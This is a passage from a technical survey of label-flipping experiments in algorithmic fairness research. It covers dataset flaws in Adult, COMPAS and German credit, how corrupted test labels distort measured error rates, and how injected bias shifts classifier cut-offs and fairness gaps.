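Adult's weakness is its positive class, an income above $50,000, because that threshold is very high for the groups that fairness studies examine. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the dataset to its source, a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and rebuilt a version with exact incomes. The threshold was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women.

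Only about one woman in nine in Adult has an income above the threshold, and so a positive label. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, although models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. The threshold also limits the effect of one-sided flips, because few women have a positive label that can be flipped to negative.

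Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold that separates the two labels from $6,000 to about $70,000 and repeated some common fairness experiments. Models had to give up much more accuracy to reach demographic parity when the threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near $50,000. The accuracy lost to fairness constraints in experiments on Adult may therefore depend on the threshold chosen for the dataset in the 1990s.

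Nearly every column in COMPAS has problems. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that the dataset records arrests instead of offences, treats "Hispanic" as a race and leaves out Pacific Islanders. The features are also biased. They quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests would have been a bad sign in a white man but told her little about a Black man, because police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. Flipping labels cannot reproduce this kind of bias, in which the same feature value means different things in different groups.

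The COMPAS data also contain a processing mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists who compiled the data applied a two-year cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders, and base rates of reoffending taken from them are too high.

Bao and colleagues object specifically to researchers who treat such records as the truth and then add more errors to study bias. When researchers flip labels in COMPAS, even the "clean" comparison model is trained on labels that depend on where police patrol. COMPAS is still in use, however. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses it as a case study, partly to respond to earlier work on the same data.

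The German credit dataset, which describes people who received loans from a German bank between 1973 and 1975, can't be used to compare men and women. Fabris and colleagues explain that one code in the data covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. Many fairness papers make this comparison, and experiments that flip labels "for women" in this dataset flip them for a mixed group of men and women. Ceccon and colleagues avoid the problem by using age as the sensitive attribute.

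The survey does credit the three benchmarks with coming from real human processes and having groups with different base rates. Because they are widely used, a reader can also be fairly sure that a researcher did not pick them to suit the method.

### More datasets or more meaning

The original labels in standard datasets are often easier to trust, an advantage that matters more given the criticism of COMPAS. No police force or employer influenced whether a chemical breaks down, and a fixed logical rule determines every label in monks1. Assuming that the labels were right before any were flipped is therefore much safer with these datasets than with criminal records.

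The nine datasets of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues range from 312 to 15,111 rows and from 6 to 1,558 features, and the protected group makes up between 15% and 76% of the rows. The base rates vary less. Five of the nine are 33% or 34% positive and none is lower, so the collection doesn't cover problems like fraud detection, where about one case in a hundred is positive.

Results from one dataset often don't hold on another. Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same income question in each US state. One method of enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and close to 5% in others. Because the effect varies this much between states, an experiment on Adult alone is weak evidence of how a method performs in general.

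Using more datasets doesn't make up for unrealistic groups. In census data, sex is associated with occupation, working hours and marital status, so a model can treat women differently through these associations even if sex isn't one of its inputs. A feature picked arbitrarily from a table of websites may have no such associations, or strong ones that don't reflect any social pattern. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may not resemble real cases of discrimination, and suggest repeating the work on fairness benchmarks.

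How much the choice of sensitive attribute and positive class matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the experiment only tests whether a repair method can detect flipped labels, trustworthy original labels may be more important than a meaningful group. An experiment meant to support a claim about how hiring bias affects women needs a dataset whose group and outcome correspond to those in the claim.

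Newer census data offer variety without giving up that meaning. The folktables package, which Ding and colleagues released with their paper, defines five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance. The data cover only the United States, with each task available for 50 states and Puerto Rico over five years, which gives 255 datasets per task. Every dataset includes age, race and sex. Researchers can also define new tasks or use other income thresholds to check whether a result depends on how the positive class is defined.

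## Which labels count as the truth when the model is tested

Accuracy and most fairness measures compare a model's predictions with labels, so the scores depend on which labels the researcher uses. In a simulation, the researcher can keep the original test labels or corrupt them in the same way as the training labels.

### Three kinds of test labels

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues score their models against three versions of the test labels. Each version represents a different situation, and the table illustrates each one with the hiring firm.

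| Test labels | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | The discrimination continues | The biased manager also judges the new applicants |
| Original | The discrimination has ended | A fair manager judges the new applicants, but the training data still come from the biased one |
| Repaired by an algorithm | The discrimination has ended, but the original labels were biased too | Nobody has fair labels for the new applicants, so the firm estimates them |

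A score on corrupted labels measures how well a model predicts the decisions of a biased process. Outside a simulation, it is often the only score available, so it is important to know how misleading it can be. In one example, Akpinar and colleagues removed some of one group's records from the training data and then applied a fairness technique. When they evaluated it on the biased data, the technique seemed to help more as the bias grew, but performance on the untouched test data did not improve significantly.

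The third option is to try to test the model without correct labels. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues apply the same correction method to the training and test data, and warn that the results should be interpreted carefully because nobody can determine the unbiased labels. Their experiment is easier than the situation it simulates because they injected the bias themselves, so they can compare the score on the repaired labels with the score on the original ones.

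Three of the six correction methods tested made the models' AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, look higher than it was. The measured gaps in false positive rates were close to their real size, although the same three methods slightly understated them at high rates of injected bias. The AUC may have been inflated because a method made the same mistakes in the training and test data. For example, if it wrongly marks certain suitable women as unsuitable in both, the model learns the mistake and is then scored as correct for repeating it. The paper suggests repairing the test labels with a different method, which might reduce the problem.

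### How flips distort the measured rates

The distortion from corrupted test labels follows a simple formula if the flips depend only on a person's group and original label. In that case, whether a suitable woman's label flips does not depend on whether the model picks her.

Let T and F be the model's true and false positive rates in one group, measured on the correct labels. The people in the group with a positive corrupted label are a mixture. A share a of them are negatives whose labels flipped, and the model picks those people at the rate F. It picks the rest at the rate T. The people with a negative corrupted label are also a mixture, in which a share b are really positive. The measured rates T′ and F′ are therefore, on average,

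T′ = (1 − a)T + aF, where a = (1 − p)u / p′

F′ = bT + (1 − b)F, where b = pd / (1 − p′).

As before, p and p′ are the group's base rates before and after the flips, d is the flip rate for positives and u is the flip rate for negatives. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives the same two shares. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) brings this mixture model into fairness research.

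If two groups are each 50% positive and 20% of the positives in one group are flipped to negative, that group's measured base rate falls to 40%. The share of its positive labels that are wrong, a, is 0, and the share of its negative labels that are wrong, b, is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. A perfect classifier still has a measured true positive rate of 100% in both groups, but its measured false positive rate is 17% in the group with the flips and 0% in the other, so it fails equalized odds by 17 percentage points.

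The next table applies the formulas to the two groups of 1,000 people from the comparison of flipping rules. Both groups start out 40% positive, and every rule has a rate of 0.2. The model is perfect in every row.

| Rule used on the test labels | True positive rate, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, other group | False positive rate, disadvantaged group | False positive rate, other group |
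|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One-sided flips in the disadvantaged group | 100% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Symmetric flips in the disadvantaged group | 73% | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| Overwriting towards positive in the other group | 100% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced overwriting | 100% | 77% | 12% | 0% |

Every rule except symmetric flips simulates discrimination against the disadvantaged group and makes the perfect model appear to favour that group. To close the apparent gap, a developer would have to pick fewer people from the disadvantaged group or more from the other, which would bring the discrimination back.

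The demographic parity gap is zero in every row because the measure uses no labels. Ceccon and colleagues consider this measure especially relevant where reliable labels are hard to get, as in employment and credit. But it does not capture whether the model picks the right people within each group.

When labels are flipped only from positive to negative, the true positive rate measured on the flipped labels is also correct. The people who keep their positive labels are a random sample of everyone in the group who deserved one, so on average the model selects the same share of them as it does of that whole set. A researcher could therefore measure equal opportunity on these labels, as long as the flips don't depend on the features.

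Label noise at the same rate in both groups can still create a gap in measured true positive rates if the groups' base rates differ, as in Adult (11.4% for women and 31.3% for men). If 10% of all test labels were flipped, regardless of sex or income, nearly half of the women with a positive label would have it by mistake, compared with a fifth of the men. A perfect model would then have a measured true positive rate of 54% for women and 80% for men.

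Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

T′ − F′ = (1 − a − b)(T − F).

Within one group, the noise shrinks the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate by a fixed factor, so a model with a larger real difference also has a larger measured one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, depends only on this difference. Menon and colleagues conclude that the model with the best balanced accuracy is the same on corrupted labels as on clean ones, and so is the model with the best AUC.

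In the hiring record, the model that rejects every woman agrees with 80% of the women's labels, while the perfect model agrees with only 70%. On balanced accuracy for women, the perfect model correctly scores higher, with 81% against 50%. Each group still has its own factor, which distorts comparisons between groups, so the perfect model's balanced accuracy is 100% for men but 81% for women.

### When the errors depend on the features

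These formulas fail if the manager's mistakes follow a pattern in the features. If the manager rejected exactly the suitable women with employment gaps, a model that made the same mistakes would beat the perfect model by any measure that uses the record's labels, including balanced accuracy.

Fogliato and colleagues work out what an auditor can still know in such cases. They assume that the auditor has an estimate of how many positives the record missed, but no idea who those people are. In the hiring record, the perfect model picks 30 of the 80 women recorded as unsuitable. An auditor who knew that 30 of the 80 were really suitable could consider two extremes:

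- If the model picked exactly those 30 women, its real false positive rate is 0 of 50, or 0%.
- If it picked none of them, its real false positive rate is 30 of 50, or 60%.

Without an assumption about the features, the auditor can't narrow the range any further. Assuming that the flips didn't depend on the features is enough to get the correct answer, 0%. A simulation that flips labels at random guarantees that this assumption holds.

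Fogliato and colleagues apply their method to COMPAS, with reoffending as the positive class. For simplicity, they assume that the police missed offences only among white defendants. For these defendants, the measured false positive rate is 23% and the measured false negative rate is 48%. However many offences the police missed, the real false positive rate must be at most 23% or the real false negative rate at least 48%. White defendants already have the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate in the data, so one or both of the racial gaps must be at least as large in reality as in the data.

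The size of the gaps is much less certain. The measured AUC for white defendants is about 0.69. If 5% of them had reoffended without an arrest, the real value could be between 0.63 and 0.76. At 12%, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, the range is 0.51 to 0.84. An AUC of 0.51 would make the score almost useless for ranking white defendants. The extreme values require the missed offenders to have the highest or lowest scores of everyone without an arrest, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely.

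### A formula that runs the wrong way

Wang and colleagues state a relation in the opposite direction. Their Lemma 1 writes the real rates as mixtures of the measured ones:

T = (1 − d)T′ + dF′

F = uT′ + (1 − u)F′.

A perfect classifier shows that this can't be right for test data. With balanced classes and symmetric flips at a rate of 0.3, its measured true and false positive rates are 0.7 and 0.3. From these, the lemma gives a true positive rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and a false positive rate of 0.42, but the real rates are 1 and 0.

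A mixture always lies between the two values that go into it. Mixing the measured rates therefore brings them closer together, whereas undoing the noise should move them apart. Solving the earlier formulas for T and F gives

T = T′ + a(T′ − F′) / (1 − a − b)

F = F′ − b(T′ − F′) / (1 − a − b),

which returns the correct values of 1 and 0 in the example. Menon and colleagues give an equivalent formula and credit the approach to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). Wang and colleagues cite both papers as precedents for their lemma.

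The error comes from a step in the proof which assumes that once we know a person's group and corrupted label, knowing the correct label as well doesn't help us predict the model's output. Wang and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that the model learned only from corrupted labels.

This assumption fits a model that has memorised its training data. Such a model predicts every corrupted training label exactly, so its real true positive rate on those people is 1 − d, as the lemma implies. For new people, the model can use only their features. A suitable woman's features are the same whether or not her label later flips, so the prediction depends on the correct label and not on the flip. Wang and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple model that could not have memorised random flips among the roughly 26,000 people in its Adult training data.

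One of the paper's examples contradicts the lemma. Group A has correct labels, and a quarter of group B's labels are wrong. A classifier has a measured true positive rate of 50% in both groups, but group B's rate is 67% when calculated with the correct labels. The lemma would give 42%, which is below group A's rate instead of above it.

Theorem 3 builds on the lemma. It applies to a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the corrupted labels, so that T′ and F′ are the same in both groups. The theorem gives the real gaps between groups 1 and 2 as

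gap in true positive rates = |T′ − F′| × |d₁ − d₂|

gap in false positive rates = |T′ − F′| × |u₁ − u₂|.

On test data, this can put the gap in the wrong place. Suppose the men's labels are correct, half of the women are suitable, and 20% of the suitable women have been relabelled as unsuitable. Measured against these labels, the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. Theorem 3 gives a gap of 10 points in true positive rates and none in false positive rates. The actual true positive rate is 80% for both groups, but the actual false positive rate is 20% for women and 30% for men. The two gaps are the same size here only because half of the women are suitable.

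The paper's Theorem 2 has a related problem. Under this theorem, if both groups have the same flip rates, equalized odds on corrupted labels guarantees equalized odds on correct ones. On test data, the guarantee also requires equal base rates, as the Adult example with 10% noise shows. The proof of Theorem 1, about the harm fairness constraints can do, uses the same step as the lemma.

Despite these errors, the paper's general warning is right: when noise differs between groups, a model that looks fair on corrupted labels will usually be unfair on correct ones. Under the correct formulas, the hidden unfairness still grows with the difference between T′ and F′, as the paper claims. A model that separates the two corrupted classes well can therefore have more hidden unfairness than one that separates them poorly.

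Wang and colleagues tested their models on labels they had not corrupted, so their experiments support the warning without relying on the lemma. They trained the models to satisfy equalized odds within a tolerance of 2 or 5 percentage points. Corrupting the training labels raised the violation on the test data from 0.5% to 8.4% in Adult and from 0.4% to 7.2% in the COMPAS data on violent crime. The violation rose in all six comparisons, though by less than one percentage point in one of them.

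### If the original labels are already wrong

Testing on the original labels works only if those labels are correct. Suppose 50 of 100 women are suitable, but an earlier manager marked 10 of them as unsuitable. The dataset then contains 40 women with positive labels. A researcher who flips 20% of those labels leaves 32, so 18 of the 50 suitable women, or 36%, now have the wrong label. The researcher would report a flip rate of only 20%.

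Testing on the supposedly clean labels would still favor models that reproduce the old bias. A perfect model would agree with only 90% of the women's original labels, and its measured false positive rate for women would be 17%. If the 10 wrongly rejected women all had employment gaps, a model could score 100% by rejecting them. Someone comparing repair methods on these labels would prefer a method that removed the new bias and kept the old one.

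Old bias in the labels can also make a researcher underestimate the tipping point, which is a flip rate of 0.5 in the hiring example. If 20% of the suitable women already have negative labels, flipping 37.5% of the remaining positive labels brings the total to 50%. A researcher who trusted the original labels would therefore put the tipping point at 0.375.

Such errors are more likely for some outcomes than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests. Treating the original labels as correct is therefore easier to defend for violent crime than for drug offences.

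Even a few label errors can change whether a model appears biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, that could fully explain the result. In COMPAS, people with the same score appear about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. A statistical test would reject this if just 20 white reoffenders had gone unrecorded, all with a score of 8 out of 10, or 30 if they were spread more evenly across scores.

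Wang and colleagues looked for existing bias by running their noise-correcting methods on datasets without adding any noise. The fairness violation fell from 4.5% to 2.9% or 1.9% in the COMPAS arrest data, depending on the method, but rose in the Adult dataset. They suggest that the arrest labels may contain more human bias than the Adult labels. This is weak evidence, because they measured the violations against the same arrest labels they suspected of bias.

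Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", but explain in a footnote that they mean only that the sets are random samples of the original data, without injected bias. An "unbiased" test set from COMPAS therefore still records arrests instead of offences.

In their baseline results, before any labels were flipped, logistic regression's true positive rate was higher for the advantaged group by 33 points in the crime data, 17 points in COMPAS and 8 points in Adult, where the groups were men and women. These gaps may come partly from old label bias and partly from real differences between the groups or the model's own limitations, and the original labels aren't enough to tell these causes apart. A gap measured after the flips is therefore hard to interpret without the gap at a flip rate of zero.

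### Why Akpinar and colleagues prefer artificial data

Akpinar and colleagues' sandbox lets users choose the data, the injected bias, the type of model, the fairness technique and the measures. It reports scores on the biased training data and the untouched test data. Besides label errors, it can inject feature errors and remove members of a group, and users can combine several biases.

The sandbox's main attraction is that it lets users test a model against the labels from before the bias was injected. This requires data that were unbiased to begin with, so the developers advise against using real data unless the user thoroughly understands their biases. The tool does accept real data, however, and offers the Adult dataset as an option.

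They accept one use of data with known flaws. If a developer knows that a dataset under-represents a group, for example, injecting more of the same bias could indicate how well a remedy works. This assumes that the added bias affects the model in the same way as the bias already there. The assumption fails for a model with a tipping point, because a little added bias can have a much larger effect near that point than far from it.

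Artificial data also let researchers compare a model with the best possible classifier, which is unknown for real datasets such as Adult and COMPAS. In their case study, Akpinar and colleagues generate three random features and choose a formula for each group that determines the best possible prediction. They then flip 40% of the resulting labels at random to represent the unpredictability of real outcomes. Even the best model would agree with only about 60% of these labels, so accuracy would be a poor measure of how close a model came to it. They instead measure how often a model makes the same prediction as the best possible classifier.

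The drawback is that artificial data contain only the patterns the researcher puts in. Features generated as three independent random numbers, for example, have none of the links found between features in a census. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that their injected biases are highly simplified, and advise users to treat the results as hypotheses for further study, not as proof that a technique works in practice.

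## How much injected bias changes a model

The same flip rate can leave one model almost unchanged and make another reject nearly everyone in a group. The difference depends mostly on whether the flips go in one direction and how well the remaining features predict group membership.

### How flips move the cut-off

Most classifiers estimate the probability that a person has a positive label and predict "positive" if it is above 0.5. Imagine an ideal model that knows each person's group and gets every probability exactly right. For a woman with particular features, let q be the probability that her original label is positive. One-sided flips at rate f reduce the probability of a positive label to (1 − f)q, so the model now predicts "positive" only if

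q > 0.5 / (1 − f).

At f = 0.2, the cut-off for women rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Suppose applicants with a certain test score have a 60% chance of being suitable. The model accepts every man with that score. Only 48% of the women with that score have a positive label, so the model rejects all of them, even though the flips affected only one suitable woman in five.

At f = 0.5 the cut-off reaches 1, and above that rate nobody in the group passes. People who are less certain to be suitable fail at lower values of f. For example, a woman with a two-in-three chance of being suitable fails once f exceeds 0.25, the lower tipping point in Blum and Stangl's model.

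If positive labels are flipped to negative at rate d and negative labels to positive at rate u, both below 0.5, the cut-off is (0.5 − u) / (1 − d − u). The table shows the cut-offs this formula gives for the earlier flipping rules at a rate of 0.2.

| Rule | Cut-off, disadvantaged group | Cut-off, other group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-sided flips in the disadvantaged group | 0.625 | 0.5 |
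| Symmetric flips in the disadvantaged group | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overwriting towards positive in the other group | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Balanced overwriting | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Symmetric flips at rates below 50% move every probability towards 0.5 without crossing it, so an ideal model's predictions stay the same. Above 50%, the predictions reverse. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* uses a 60% rate. If those flips are symmetric, an ideal model would learn to predict the wrong label for everyone in the affected subgroups.

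The number of predictions that change depends on how many people fall between the old cut-off and the new one. If the features identify suitable applicants almost with certainty, hardly anyone has a q between 0.5 and 0.625, so a flip rate of 0.2 changes few predictions.

### When the features don't reveal the group

A model that can't tell who belongs to the disadvantaged group can't apply a separate cut-off to it. Suppose a share w of the people with certain features belong to the group, and q is the same for everyone with those features. Only the labels of that share can be flipped, so the probability of a positive label falls from q to (1 − wf)q, and the cut-off becomes 0.5 / (1 − wf) for both groups.

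| Share of the disadvantaged group among similar people (w) | f = 0.2 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (features reveal the group) | 0.625 | Nobody passes | Nobody passes |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 11% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derived the two extreme cases by treating a model's estimate as an average of each group's probability, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to that group. If the features reveal a person's group, the harm is confined to the group with flipped labels and appears as a gap between groups. If they don't, the true positive rate falls for everyone, and a fairness measure may not detect the problem. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) uses the same weighted average.

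### One-sided flips in eight comparisons

Ceccon and colleagues tested one-sided flips on eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They did ten runs at each flip rate and injected no errors into the test labels. They left the sensitive attribute out of the models' inputs, so the models could treat the groups differently only through proxies, which are features that partly or wholly reveal the group.

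To measure the strength of the proxies, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict the group from the other features. Its AUC is 0.5 if the features carry no information about the group and 1 if they predict it perfectly. The table shows this AUC next to the equal opportunity gap, which is given in percentage points in favour of the advantaged group. The models are logistic regression for the tabular datasets and neural networks for the two image datasets.

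| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap at f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest images, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
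| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

A flip rate of 0.2 for women changes only about 0.7% of the labels in Adult, but the model's true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 40%. The rate for men stayed at 61%. About a quarter of the high-income women the model used to identify were apparently close enough to the cut-off to drop below it.

At f = 0.8, an ideal model that knew everyone's sex would predict a high income for no women. The real model still identified 7% of the high-income women, probably because their other features looked like a man's. Random forests and support vector machines gave almost the same results as logistic regression on Adult. Removing the sex column doesn't stop a model from learning discrimination against women.

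The four combinations with the strongest proxies have the four largest gaps at f = 1. In COMPAS and Folktables, the change in the gap was not statistically significant even at f = 1. The datasets differ in many other ways, so Ceccon and colleagues ran a more direct test. They deleted the feature most correlated with the sensitive attribute, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining features no longer predicted the group. In Adult and Folktables, the gap grew more slowly with the flip rate as the proxies got weaker.

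They conclude that removing proxies can reduce the risk of discrimination. In a separate demonstration, deleting the single strongest proxy sharply reduced the gap between married and unmarried people in Adult but made little difference in Folktables. But the cut-off argument suggests that hiding the group spreads the effect of the flips over everyone instead of undoing it. If half the people with a certain test score are women, then at f = 0.2, hiding sex lowers the women's cut-off from 0.625 to 0.56 but raises the men's from 0.5 to 0.56.

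### When a small gap means that everyone is worse off

The separate true positive rates show that the COMPAS model does not resist the injected bias, even though the gap is slightly smaller at f = 1 than with no flips. In COMPAS, "no reoffence" is the positive label, so the true positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders that the model classified correctly.

| Dataset and group | f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 |
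|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, white | 85% | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| COMPAS, African-American | 68% | 55% | 11% | 7% |
| Folktables, white | 83% | 82% | 77% | 75% |
| Folktables, other | 79% | 77% | 69% | 66% |

Flipping labels only for African-American defendants made the model wrongly predict reoffending for most white defendants too. The effect was stronger in the support vector machine, which at f = 1 wrongly predicted reoffending for everyone in both groups who did not reoffend. Because its true positive rate was 0% in both groups, it still fully satisfied equal opportunity.

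Group size can explain why COMPAS changed so much more than Folktables. Proxy strength can't, because it is almost the same in both. The disadvantaged group makes up 40% of COMPAS and 11% of Folktables, according to Ceccon and colleagues. If the features carried no information about race, the common cut-off at f = 1 would be 0.83 in COMPAS and 0.56 in Folktables. Few COMPAS defendants would reach 0.83, because the features also predict reoffending poorly.

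One result in the chest images doesn't fit the argument. The men's true positive rate rose from 46% to 59% at f = 0.8, although only women's labels had changed. With a fixed cut-off, the men's rate would have stayed about the same or fallen.

Ceccon and colleagues also tried to detect the flips without correct labels. Their measure compares how well a model separates positives from negatives in each group, assuming that wrong labels make this harder in the disadvantaged group. The measure rose with the flip rate in nearly every dataset but barely changed in COMPAS, where the bias did some of the most damage. They acknowledge that data properties alone may not distinguish a biased record from one that correctly records a real difference between groups.

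### Wrong labels and missing people

Removing people in the disadvantaged group from the training data hardly changed the equal opportunity gap in most of Ceccon and colleagues' comparisons. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the group and kept the test data intact, to test many researchers' view that models are unfair because their training data has too few people from disadvantaged groups. In Folktables, the gap stayed at 5 points even when the training data contained only white people.

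Removing people at random makes a group smaller but leaves the same share of positive labels among those who remain, so the group's cut-off doesn't move. The model has fewer examples from that group, but it can also learn from the other group's examples if the same features predict the outcome in both.

Borrowing works less well on the Adult dataset, where removing every woman from the training data raised the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 points. Flipping the labels of a fifth of the high-income women also raised it to 21 points.

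Ceccon and colleagues then asked whether a developer with mislabelled data would do better to leave the disadvantaged group out entirely. At f = 0.2, leaving it out produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, and they concluded that omission "may become preferable".

The evidence for this is weak, because in five of those six comparisons the improvement was smaller than one standard deviation. The exception was marital status in Adult, where leaving out unmarried and divorced people reduced the gap by 13 points, with a standard deviation of 6. But leaving them out also reduced the gap by 7 points when no labels were flipped, so only part of the benefit came from avoiding wrong labels. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups first for testing.

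### Random noise up to 50%

Jackson and colleagues compared random and targeted noise on 15 datasets and 22 models. In the random condition, they flipped up to half of all labels regardless of group or class. The table shows average accuracy and AUC, as percentages, for four of the models. CatBoost and Robust-GBDT combine many small decision trees. FT Transformer is a neural network that learns how much weight to give each feature, and SVM is a support vector machine.

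| Model | No noise: accuracy / AUC | 10–20% noise | 30–40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | 85.4 / 83.0 | 84.9 / 81.4 | 84.3 / 79.0 |
| CatBoost | 85.1 / 84.0 | 84.9 / 81.9 | 83.6 / 78.8 |
| FT Transformer | 85.1 / 82.4 | 85.0 / 81.1 | 84.0 / 81.0 |
| SVM | 83.4 / 78.3 | 81.2 / 76.4 | 78.1 / 71.8 |

The cut-off argument predicts these small losses, since symmetric flips below 50% do not move the cut-off. Performance fell significantly only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. However, the statistical test behind the claim of "no significant degradation" up to 40% was not very sensitive, since it did not count average drops of almost 6 points as significant.

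An ideal model would lose no accuracy, so the losses must come from limited data and imperfect models. Noise at a rate of 40% shrinks the difference between a likely and an unlikely case to a fifth of its original size, which makes it harder to learn from a limited number of examples. Jackson and colleagues report correlations consistent with this. CatBoost and the SVM lost more accuracy on datasets with more features, both in absolute number and relative to the number of rows.

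The same weakness lets random noise create gaps between groups. In a dataset about colleges with low completion rates, 30% random noise almost doubled the SVM's equalized odds gap between colleges with many veterans and other colleges, from 0.065 to 0.124. In data on hospital readmissions, the same noise slightly reduced the gap. Jackson and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how rare positive labels are in each group.

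Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, also used random flips, but reported much worse results for accuracy. They flipped up to 40% of the labels, of the recorded sexes or races, or of both in the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets and in a dataset of online students. Accuracy fell as label noise rose in every dataset except COMPAS, where the trend was less clear. Their fairness measure, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, mostly stayed stable or improved.

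Much of this pattern comes from the test labels. Vargas and Delgadillo added noise before splitting the data, so their test labels were noisy too. A model that matched 85% of the correct labels would match only 57% of test labels with 40% noise, even if the noise had not affected its training. CatBoost could not have stayed above 83% in the other study if the test labels there had been equally noisy.

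Noise in the test labels can also hide unfairness. If half of each group is positive, random flips leave the average of the two gaps unchanged when both gaps go in the same direction, and shrink it when they don't. Flipping the recorded sex puts some men among the women and some women among the men, which brings the two groups' measured rates closer together, whatever the model does. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that their measure may make an unfair model look fair. Their noise ignores group membership, so their results reveal little about discrimination, but they do show how easily a noisy test can hide unfairness.

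### Noise aimed at one subgroup

Jackson and colleagues added label noise to one subgroup at a rate of 30%, mostly in one direction. This changed only about 7% of all labels but did more damage than much higher rates of random noise. The AUC of ResNet, a deep neural network, fell by 4.4% on average. Equal opportunity gaps grew by about 22 points on average, and the equalized odds measure rose by 0.35 for the worst-affected models.

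Jackson and colleagues conclude that models resist random noise but are affected by even small amounts of biased noise. However, their two conditions differ in both whose labels are flipped and the direction of the flips. According to the cut-off argument, direction matters more, because symmetric flips at a rate of 30% would leave the cut-off at 0.5 even if they affected only one subgroup. Testing one-sided flips across the whole population, or symmetric flips in the subgroup alone, would show which difference explains the result.

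The share of labels flipped also matters. If half the poor people in the data on high blood pressure have the condition, 30% targeted noise flips 60% of their positive labels, and an ideal model would diagnose no poor people. CatBoost's accuracy on this dataset fell much faster under targeted noise than under random noise that changed the same number of labels.

Symmetric noise in a small subgroup can still bias a model in practice. In the college data, only 6.5% of rows met both conditions of the correlated rule, which flips labels in both directions. Yet the equalized odds measure for veterans more than tripled as the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%. An ideal model's predictions would not have changed. But at a 40% flip rate, a college with a 10% chance of a positive label appears to have a 42% chance, so a small estimation error can push it over the 0.5 threshold.

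Two other results show that injected bias can cause harm beyond the group it targets. Under the concatenated rule, which covers most of the income data, accuracy fell by about 4% across models. In the hospital data, where the flip rate rose with age, the 30-to-40 age group ended up with a larger equalized odds gap even though its labels were flipped less often. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to the extra positive labels among older patients, which distorted the model's false positive rates for younger ones. A model that cannot fully separate the age groups would make this kind of mistake.

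### How accuracy hides the harm

The effect is clearest in the unemployment dataset, where accuracy stayed at about 97% for every kind of training data but fairness got much worse. Under targeted noise, logistic regression's equal opportunity gap reached 79 points, compared with disparities of about 16 points on the original labels. Label Group DRO, a method designed to protect the worst-off group, did even worse, with disparities increasing by about 90 points.

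About 3.4% of people in this dataset have a positive label (unemployed), so a model that predicted "not unemployed" for everyone would be almost 97% accurate. The flips mostly turned negative labels in one racial subgroup into positive ones. If 30% of the negatives flip, the subgroup's cut-off for predicting unemployment drops from a probability of 0.5 to 0.29. Few people have a probability between those values, so the change hardly affects overall accuracy. But they can include a large share of the people who are really unemployed, which is why the subgroup's true positive rate changes so much. This explains the direction of the change, but not its size.

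AUC, too, may barely change when injected bias makes a model much less fair, as happened with ResNet on the income and public health insurance datasets. One-sided flips multiply every probability in a subgroup by the same factor, so the ranking within the subgroup stays the same and only comparisons between its members and other people change. On the data on deaths in intensive care, however, ResNet's AUC fell sharply while the fairness measures stayed fairly stable.

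### Why some models change less

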